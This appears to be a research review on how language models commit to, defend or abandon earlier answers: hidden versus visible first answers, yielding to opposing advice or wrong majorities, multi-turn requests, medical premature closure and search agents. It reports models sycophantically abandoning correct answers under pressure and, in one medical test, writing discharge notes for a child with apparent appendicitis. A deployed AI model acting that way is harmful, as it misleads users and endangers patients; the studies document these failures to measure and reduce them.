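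The over-reaction was clearest when the advice was weak. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have no effect. With the first answer hidden, Gemma still switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. That threshold rose to 92% for advisers with 60% accuracy and 96% for those with 70%. An ideal reasoner would switch only if its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy.

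The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was from the ideal:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agreeing | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Opposing | −0.300 | +0.086 |

When advice opposed its answer, Gemma was closer to the ideal if it could see that answer, because its tendency to keep the answer partly cancelled its over-reaction to the advice. It switched in 39.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. A model with 85% confidence should switch only when the adviser is 90% or 100% accurate, which is two of the six accuracy levels, or 33% of trials. Gemma's confidence varied from question to question, but 39.2% is probably much closer to the right rate.

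The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a visible answer influences a model than that it makes the model rigid. After subtracting the boost from seeing its answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma still over-reacted to opposing advice, by a factor of 2.0. They found no sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to evidence that supports one's choice, but when the answer was visible, Gemma's confidence was often too close to its maximum to tell.

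Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may cause the over-reaction by teaching models to defer to others. But they would expect a deferential model to give too much weight to agreement too, and Gemma barely did. They didn't run the experiment on base models, so the role of post-training is still a guess.

### Copying, context and ownership

Gemma might have kept its visible answers by copying the letter without reading the question again. To check this, the researchers asked it which of a pair of two-digit numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes. In some trials, they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, but its own right answer in 8.8%.

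Gemma must therefore have taken the question into account. But the right answer was obvious here, and the model may rely more on a visible letter when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes. It also kept the planted error in about a quarter of trials, perhaps partly because the advice sometimes supported that error.

Models may also give more weight to anything written in the conversation than to facts they have to recall. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues made up 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the text. The model changed 33.2% of its first answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were visible. This gap is 16 points, compared with 19 originally, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it is significantly smaller.

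In the third control, the prompt credited the first answer to another language model. Gemma then changed that answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, so the bias disappeared. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favors its own answer, not just any answer it sees. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models are more confident in an option when it appears in their own turn. However, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and Gemma never received such a warning about its own answers.

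A later experiment found that ownership made little difference when the model could see reasoning as well as an answer. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, had Qwen3.5-27B answer four-option questions after a few sentences of reasoning. The model then saw a note saying another participant had chosen a particular wrong option. On questions the model got right only some of the time, the note led it to abandon 27.6% of its right answers when its earlier reply was hidden and 1.9% when the reply was visible. When the note came with a persuasive false argument, the figures were 40.2% and 20.5%.

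The earlier reply gave almost the same protection when it was presented as another participant's solution as when it was presented as the model's own. After subtracting changes that occurred without advice, the reply reduced the effect of the bare note by 22.3 points when attributed to the model and 22.2 when attributed to someone else. With the false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points.

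The two studies may both be right, because an argument can persuade a model regardless of who wrote it, but a model shown only an answer letter has no reason to accept it except its source. Ni also tried crediting an answer without an argument to someone else, which is closer to Kumaran and colleagues' test, but the result was inconclusive because about a fifth of those replies hit the length limit.

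Ni's results for wrong first answers suggest that the model often defends bad reasoning, when it would make sense to defend only good reasoning. Given a note naming the right option, the model corrected 80.2% of these answers when its earlier reply was absent and 23.3% when it was visible. Some of this difference appeared even without a note, but about 40 percentage points remained after allowing for that. With the earlier reply visible, adding a correct explanation to the note raised the correction rate from 23.3% to 71.4%, so the model could still change its answer when given a reason.

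### Other models in the original study

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude test on three other models. Two of them, GPT-4o and o1-preview, got a harder version with options closer together. The "error in confidence" columns give the difference from the ideal when there was no advice:

| Model | Changed under opposing advice, hidden | Changed under opposing advice, visible | Error in confidence, hidden | Error in confidence, visible | Over-reaction to opposing advice, hidden |
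|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +0.001 | +0.210 | 2.6 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.079 | +0.144 | 3.4 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.154 | +0.136 | 2.4 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available | not available |

GPT-4o tended to keep an answer it could see, but gave it up easily when advised against it. Without advice, it changed 0.7% of its visible answers and 35.2% of its hidden ones. Under opposing advice, seeing the answer made almost no difference to how often it changed its answer.

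The hidden condition isn't a neutral baseline for GPT-4o, however. The model's confidence fell by 15 points when "xx" replaced its first answer, even though it received no new information. The placeholder, or the offer to change its answer, may have caused the drop. About half of the 29-point difference between its confidence in the visible and hidden conditions therefore comes from this drop, not from a boost in the visible condition.

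The result for o1-preview is harder to interpret because this model reasons before it answers, so relying on its first answer could be sensible. The researchers also tested it on only 150 questions per condition.

They also tested a fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, on a division task. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). Since the model evidently couldn't use the advice, they didn't analyse it further.

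To see whether the pattern applied beyond latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on factual questions with four options. Its inputs were Gemma's initial confidence, the advice, and whether the first answer was visible. The same statistical model closely predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on maths problems. But those problems were also multiple choice, and the prompts still stated the adviser's accuracy, which real users rarely state.

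### Newer models and free-form answers

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026; a different Ni) hid four open models' first answers from them. The models completed sentences in their own words, and each sentence required two facts, such as the country where the Sagrada Família stands and its capital. The researchers used only facts the model knew and sentences it had completed correctly on its first try. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, and the model tried again.

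In the hidden version, "(answer submitted)" replaced the model's first answer. In a third version, the model hadn't answered before it heard from the others. The table shows how often it adopted their wrong answer:

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
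| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the four models gave in less when they could see their first answer. The difference was very large for the smallest Qwen model and modest for Gemma. Llama, the oldest of the four, gave in more when it could see its first answer. This may be partly because its prompts were formatted differently, with the other participants' statements inside the user's message. Ni and Zou had not planned these comparisons and describe them as exploratory.

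Every first answer in this experiment was right, so the models would have done better to keep it. They also still had the relevant knowledge when they gave in. With the first answer hidden, the internal activity of all four models still favoured the correct unstated step (Spain, in the example) over an unrelated one, even as they gave the wrong final answer. In a separate run that did not hide the first answer, the researchers strengthened the correct step inside the smaller Qwen model after it had given in. This made the original answer its most likely reply in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated step.

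*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. Huang and Zhang tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of their questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, and the models wrote free-form replies that ended with a verdict. The researchers calculated how often a model would change its verdict if it ignored its first answer and drew a new one, rather than hiding the first answer. This avoids the risk that a placeholder will affect the model's behavior.

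Suppose a model calls an action acceptable in 80% of fresh conversations, but the current conversation contains the verdict "wrong". If the model ignored that verdict, it would change it 80% of the time. When the verdict went against their usual view, nine models changed it at 53% of the expected rate if it was given alone, and at about 40% if it came with reasons. In the example, the model would change the verdict about 42% of the time, or 32% with reasons. Current models are therefore still less likely to change an answer when it is visible, and not only on multiple-choice questions.

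That attachment gave little protection against a user who disagreed. Giving reasons with the verdict reduced the effect of the user's opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average, compared with giving the verdict alone. GPT-4o similarly showed strong attachment when it received no advice and little resistance when it did.

The response to disagreement also varied widely with the model and the wording, so the over-reaction that Kumaran and colleagues found is not a fixed property of language models. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge that named no alternative. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 13 points more often after the opposing opinion and 22 points more often after the mild challenge. Claude Opus 5 barely changed how often it switched verdicts in either case.

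Models also sometimes change an answer because they have rechecked it, rather than to agree with the user. Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic problems, which have a right answer. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. After an opposing opinion, it changed wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new work, and it changed right answers about 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

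### Attempts to reduce the bias

Hiding the first answer is the simplest remedy, but it can make a model too easy to sway. For Gemma 3 12B, it removed the overconfidence that appeared without advice but left the model much too sensitive to opposing advice. For Qwen3.5-4B, it raised the rate of giving in to a wrong majority from 8% to 89%.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a narrower fix. They leave the answer visible but present it as the user's when they ask the model how confident it is. This reduced overconfidence in their multiple-choice tests. The fix doesn't change the model, and they did not test it on open-ended tasks, where it is harder to say which answers are right.

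In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the bias by training GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 on 2,500 synthetic examples. In 2,000 of these, the model had to assess the same features both as part of the option it had chosen and as part of one it had rejected. The other 500 trained it to base its judgements on the facts provided.

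They measured the bias in two ways. In a memory test, the model chose among five options and then had to say which features belonged to which option. In an evaluation test, it described neutral features of the options, and GPT-4o scored each description from −5 (unfavourable) to +5 (favourable). The results for GPT-4o mini were:

| Measure | Chosen option, before | Rejected options, before | Chosen option, after | Rejected options, after |
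|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features matched correctly | 66% | 34% | 47% | 53% |
| Favourability of descriptions | +1.76 | −2.54 | +0.13 | −0.10 |

Training reduced the bias by an average of 81.5% in the memory test and 94.3% in the evaluation test across the four models. The evaluation result is more convincing. In the memory test, the gap for GPT-4o mini closed partly because the model became worse at remembering the option it had chosen. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 also had gaps of only about 7 and 6 points for positive features before training, so large percentage reductions for them amount to a few points, measured over 50 trials per model.

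Prompts alone were less reliable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in the evaluation test by 88% on average, but it raised Qwen3's memory gap for positive features from 7 points to 28. The training did not worsen the models' scores on a test of social bias.

The two tests measure whether a model describes and remembers its choice too favourably, not whether it changes its mind when it should. Zhuang and colleagues did not hide first answers or give the models opposing advice. A model that describes all the options fairly might still stick to its first answer too often when it can see it, or abandon it as soon as someone disagrees.

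## Questions whose details arrive bit by bit

Kumaran and colleagues gave their models a complete question before the first answer. But in everyday use, people often begin with a vague request and add details over several messages. A model that answers straight away has to guess what is missing, as the models did when Sadi and colleagues asked about an unnamed chief. If it keeps its guess after the user supplies the missing details, it has committed early.

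### One request, delivered in three ways

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting complete requests into pieces. One was a school maths problem that asks how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The first piece asked only how long it would take him to get ready for a snowball fight, and the others supplied the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it receives the detail about melting might give three hours, when the right answer is five.

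The researchers gave the model either the original request, all its pieces joined in one message, or the pieces spread over several turns. In the last condition, GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The tested model wasn't told that more details would follow. On tasks with a right answer, the model could make several attempts, and the conversation ended as soon as it answered correctly.

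The joined condition controls for rewording. Splitting a request changes its wording, which could lose information or make the request harder to understand. But models given all the reworded pieces in one message averaged 95.1% of their scores on the original requests, compared with only 61% when the same pieces came over several turns, so rewording explains little of the loss.

The experiment covered 15 models and 600 requests across six tasks, with ten runs of each request in each condition. GPT-4.1's scores, out of 100, were:

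| Task | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the details came gradually, with an average loss of 39%. Stronger models lost nearly as much as weaker ones, with Gemini 2.5 Pro losing about 36% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B about 38%. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost similar amounts. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, even splitting a request into two pieces caused a loss.

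Spreading a task over several turns doesn't by itself make answers worse. The same two models translated a ten-sentence document about as well when they received two sentences per turn as when they received all ten at once. Each new sentence adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

### Less able or less reliable?

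Laban and colleagues split the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They measured aptitude by the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a request, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the details came gradually, aptitude fell by 16% on average compared with the original requests, while unreliability rose by 112%.

This division depends heavily on how the measures are defined. On a pass-or-fail task, two successes in ten attempts are enough for an aptitude of 100. A model that succeeds ten times out of ten with the original request and six times out of ten with the split one loses no aptitude, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The result does show that models could often complete a split request in at least some conversations, so a knowledge gap can't explain why they failed in the others.

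Random decoding is a more plausible cause of such variation, but it explains only some of it. With the original requests, lowering GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. With the split requests, the same change cut it only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o mini's stayed at about 50. Even when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0, both models' unreliability was still about 30 points. Commercial models still vary slightly at that setting, and Laban and colleagues suggest that a difference of one token in an early turn can change the rest of a conversation. If so, the model's early guess is partly random but still shapes its later answers.

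### When the first attempt came

If early guesses cause the poor results, models that wait should do better. To check this, the researchers grouped the coding and maths conversations by how far each had progressed when the model first attempted a full answer. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer in the first turn.

| Point of the first attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% of the conversation | 30.9 |
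| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

The pattern is strong, though slightly less uniform than Laban and colleagues describe. They say waiting helped every model, but the scores of OLMo 2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from the second-to-last group to the last.

This is a correlation, and early attempts and bad outcomes may share a cause. A problem whose first piece looks complete may prompt an early answer and also be harder to solve correctly. The groups may also contain different mixtures of coding and maths problems. The grading rule could matter too. A correct answer ended the conversation, so a correct first attempt always came in the final turn. If the researchers measured progress against the number of turns that took place, all of those successes fell in the last group.

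The length of correct answers is better evidence that early guesses persist. Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the details came gradually and 668 when the model had the original request. The models solved fewer of the split requests, and those they solved were presumably easier, so one would expect shorter programs. Laban and colleagues attribute the extra length to assumptions that the models never removed.

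An experimenter can also control when the model has to answer. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,035 medical cases whose evidence arrived over several turns. Asking for the diagnosis later raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis the model committed to by up to 62.6%. Differences between cases can't explain this gain, because the researchers chose the timing. But the model also had more evidence by then, so the gain doesn't show that an early diagnosis makes a later one less accurate.

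### Removing the model's earlier replies

One can test whether a model's earlier answers do harm by restating every detail at the end and checking whether the earlier conversation still affects the result. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that restated all the pieces, GPT-4o's average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces together with no earlier conversation, so something in the history lowered the score by about 14 points.

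That history included both the user's messages and the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) removed only the replies, much as Kumaran and colleagues hid the first answer. On split maths problems, this recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the conversations where removing the replies corrected the answer, the model had originally invented a detail in an early turn and carried it through to the final answer. In others, flawed reasoning in an earlier reply had led it to conclude that the problem was impossible.

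*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found the same effect in six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting the earlier replies raised average accuracy by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Deleting text also moves the remaining messages closer together, so the researchers hid the replies from five of the models without moving anything else. The gains were similar, at 2.2 to 12.6 points. Wrong earlier replies also biased later answers.

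Together, these experiments are strong evidence that a model's own replies cause some of the loss. The replies don't account for all of it, since neither removal fully closed the gap. Models may also neglect some of what the user says. In Laban and colleagues' summary task, the user supplied new documents in each turn. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns. A model that overlooks a detail in the middle of a conversation will get the answer wrong even if it never guessed early.

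### Did the model misunderstand the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that guessing early is a rational response to training that rewards helpful replies and penalises evasive ones. In their view, the main problem is the gap between what users mean and what models infer. They express this as

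P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where C is the conversation, R is a response, and the sum runs over every intent I the user might have. The first factor is the chance of giving that response to a known intent, and the second is the chance of inferring that intent from the conversation. If a model completes 95% of the tasks it understands but understands only half of them, it will succeed about 48% of the time, assuming it always fails when it misunderstands.

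Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model can recover. Instead, they add a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The assistant then answers that request. To write rules for the mediator, another model compared failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests, using five examples per task. The table gives average scores on coding, database, tool and maths tasks:

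| Model | Original request | Pieces over several turns | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Laban and colleagues had shuffled the pieces, which can make a conversation confusing, but the loss remained when Liu and colleagues put them in a logical order. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem either. A summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised it to 56.5.

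The argument about missing information applies to people who never state what they want. It fits these test conversations poorly because the simulated user has supplied every detail by the end. The joined condition shows that models can usually infer the intent from those details. In Laban and colleagues' follow-up experiment, GPT-4o mini scored 84.4 on the joined details, higher than its score with the mediator. The comparison is rough because the two studies ran the tasks differently, but the details evidently didn't need much interpretation.

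The mediator's success also doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. One of its sample rules is to use details "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore the AI's responses. The assistant then sees only the rewritten request. The mediator thus both clarifies what the user wants and hides the assistant's earlier guesses, and either change could have raised the scores. A better test would put the clarified request at the end of the old conversation. The last message that restated all the pieces comes close to this, and with it GPT-4o still scored well below its result in a fresh conversation.

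The two explanations also overlap. Liu and colleagues describe models that treat a user's next fragment as approval of an earlier assumption when the user meant to correct it. The model misunderstands the user because of its own earlier guess. Their account gives a good reason why models guess early, similar to the incentive argument of Kalai and colleagues, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that the guess affects later answers.

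Their claim about training is also doubtful. In *TurnWise* (2026), training on multi-turn conversations improved a model's replies at every turn and slowed the decline over longer conversations. This is only indirect evidence that training could reduce the loss studied here, because the test didn't split requests into pieces and a stronger model had written the earlier replies.

### Repairing the turn that went wrong

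Discarding all the earlier replies also discards any useful work in them. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, try to find and repair only the turn that the assistant misread. Suppose a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. Every flight it proposes will be wrong, but the user's rejection of one doesn't show which recorded requirement is at fault.

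Their method, Loci, considers each remaining possibility and asks which recorded requirements would have to be wrong if that possibility were the user's target. For example, an assistant trying to guess an animal has recorded that it is a bird, can fly and lives in a cold place. The user rejects "snowy owl", leaving three candidates. If each recorded fact has a 90% chance of being right, a candidate's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for every fact it fits and by 0.1 for every fact it contradicts:

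| Candidate | Facts it contradicts | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | Can fly | 0.081 | 47.4% |
| Parrot | Cold place | 0.081 | 47.4% |
| Polar bear | Bird, can fly | 0.009 | 5.3% |

The probability that a fact is wrong is the total share of the candidates that contradict it. This gives 53% for "can fly", 47% for "cold place" and 5% for "bird", so "can fly" is the most likely to be wrong. Loci keeps each fact, checks it with the user or deletes it, depending on this probability.

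Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on games of 20 Questions with planted errors. At the highest error rate, the fact Loci ranked as most suspect was wrong in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. They then let Llama 3.1 8B write its own questions and make its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for checking the most recent facts first and 41.8 for starting again.

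Llama was worse than Loci at finding Llama's own errors. Recovery took 41.1% fewer interactions on average with Loci than when Llama ranked the turns itself and used the same checking procedure. This resembles Tsui's finding that models often fail to correct errors in their own replies, although Loci also had the advantage of comparing all the candidates systematically.

These repairs are interventions, so they show that removing a misreading can make a failed conversation succeed. They are weaker evidence that language models naturally keep misreadings, because the experiment stored each reading as a filter, so an error kept ruling out candidates until something removed it. The method also assumes that the user has a fixed target on a known list and answers checks reliably.

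*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) comes closer to testing persistence in ordinary conversations. It changes one of the assistant's replies at a time, then replays the recorded user messages, so researchers can trace a difference in the outcome to that reply. Morosini and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing selected turns can sometimes improve the result.

### Medical answers without enough information

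Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis or plan too soon. They removed the right option from 495 multiple-choice questions taken from two medical tests, MedQA and AfriMed-QA. They then prompted the models to choose the best option, or to abstain if none was appropriate.

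The researchers also used 861 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations, some of which lacked important details. Doctors wrote another 191 requests to provoke unsafe answers. For each group, the table gives the share of replies in which the model answered when it should instead have abstained, asked for more information, referred the patient for care or refused. The second figure is the share after the researchers added a prompt encouraging caution.

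| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| AfriMed-QA | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| HealthBench | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
| Adversarial requests | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

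The cautious prompt helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved most on the multiple-choice questions, but it also got fewer of the unaltered questions right, so some of its improvement came from answering less often in general. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the unaltered questions. For them, the prompt mostly prevented answers they should not have given, which suggests they had some usable information about whether the right option was missing.

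On HealthBench, the models were more cautious when the danger was obvious. Among questions that lacked context, they answered too readily in 5% to 36% of cases with signs of an emergency and 73% to 96% of cases that seemed harmless. In one of the seemingly harmless cases, a patient described recurring hand tremors with no other details. Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. With the cautious prompt, it put seeing a healthcare provider first and explained when to seek emergency care.

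The adversarial requests don't all measure the same failure. One described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and included an instruction to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Some replies identified appendicitis as the leading diagnosis but still included the notes. The request contained enough information, and the mistake was following a dangerous instruction. Other language models graded the open-ended replies, so the rates for those replies also depend on the graders' judgement.

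These results show models answering too soon, which is only the first half of early commitment. Handler and colleagues didn't then give the models the missing information to see whether they would change their answers. A habit of guessing would explain the multiple-choice results equally well.

### Agents that settle on one reading

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching for documents and deciding what to do next. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta (2026) studied agents that may settle on one reading of the evidence and then defend it. In the main test, an agent using Llama 3.1 70B attempted 100 questions that required searching for facts, ten times each at temperature 0.5.

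To detect settling, Mehta recorded the network's internal activity at the end of the fourth step of every run. The measure compares this activity across runs:

similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers that describes the activity in run i. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Ten runs give 45 pairs. If the runs have seen different documents but their activity is very similar, Mehta takes this as a sign that the agent has settled on an interpretation.

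On questions where activity was more similar, the number of steps varied less across runs. The correlation between similarity and this variation was −0.35 for Llama and −0.65 for Qwen 2.5 72B. But similarity did not show whether the agent was right. Among the harder questions, similarity averaged 0.935 on those Llama consistently got wrong and 0.903 on those it mostly got right, a difference that could easily be chance.

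Much of this signal has a simpler explanation. Runs that find similar documents should have similar internal activity and take similar numbers of steps. After Mehta adjusted for overlap in the full text of the documents, the correlation for Llama disappeared. Even without this adjustment, it was close to zero on the harder questions, where settling too soon should matter most.

A classifier trained on the internal activity could still separate consistent from inconsistent questions. Its AUROC reached 0.97 for Llama, but only after Mehta dropped the 60% of questions in the middle of the consistency ranking. With every question included, the best figures were 0.85 for Llama and 0.88 for Qwen. The method also needs several runs of the same question, so a single run isn't enough to show that an agent has settled.

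If the signal identified unsettled questions, a developer could make more attempts at those and fewer at the rest. Mehta tested this on 150 harder questions, where a single run was right 59% of the time and voting over several runs added nine points. Similarity at the fourth step did not help allocate attempts, since these runs lasted 15 to 22 steps. Using similarity at the final step beat a fixed number of attempts by 1.5 to 3.5 points for the same amount of computation. However, the internal signal beat a simpler method, which compares only the answers and stops once they agree, only with about two attempts. Beyond three, the simpler method did at least as well.

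Mehta also tried to make the agent commit by adding a prompt after the third step that told it to choose a strategy and not change it. The number of steps varied 28% less than with a neutral prompt of the same length, but only 15% less than with no added prompt, and the 15% difference could be chance. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% with no added prompt, a difference that could also be chance. The agent already answered most of these questions correctly, so it had few mistaken readings to commit to.

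None of these experiments gave an agent evidence against its first interpretation. Mehta suggests replaying the same documents in every run, which would show whether similar activity comes from the agent's reasoning or from what it has read. To test whether an agent defends its interpretation, an experimenter could let the agent settle on one, then replace the next document with a document that contradicts that interpretation.
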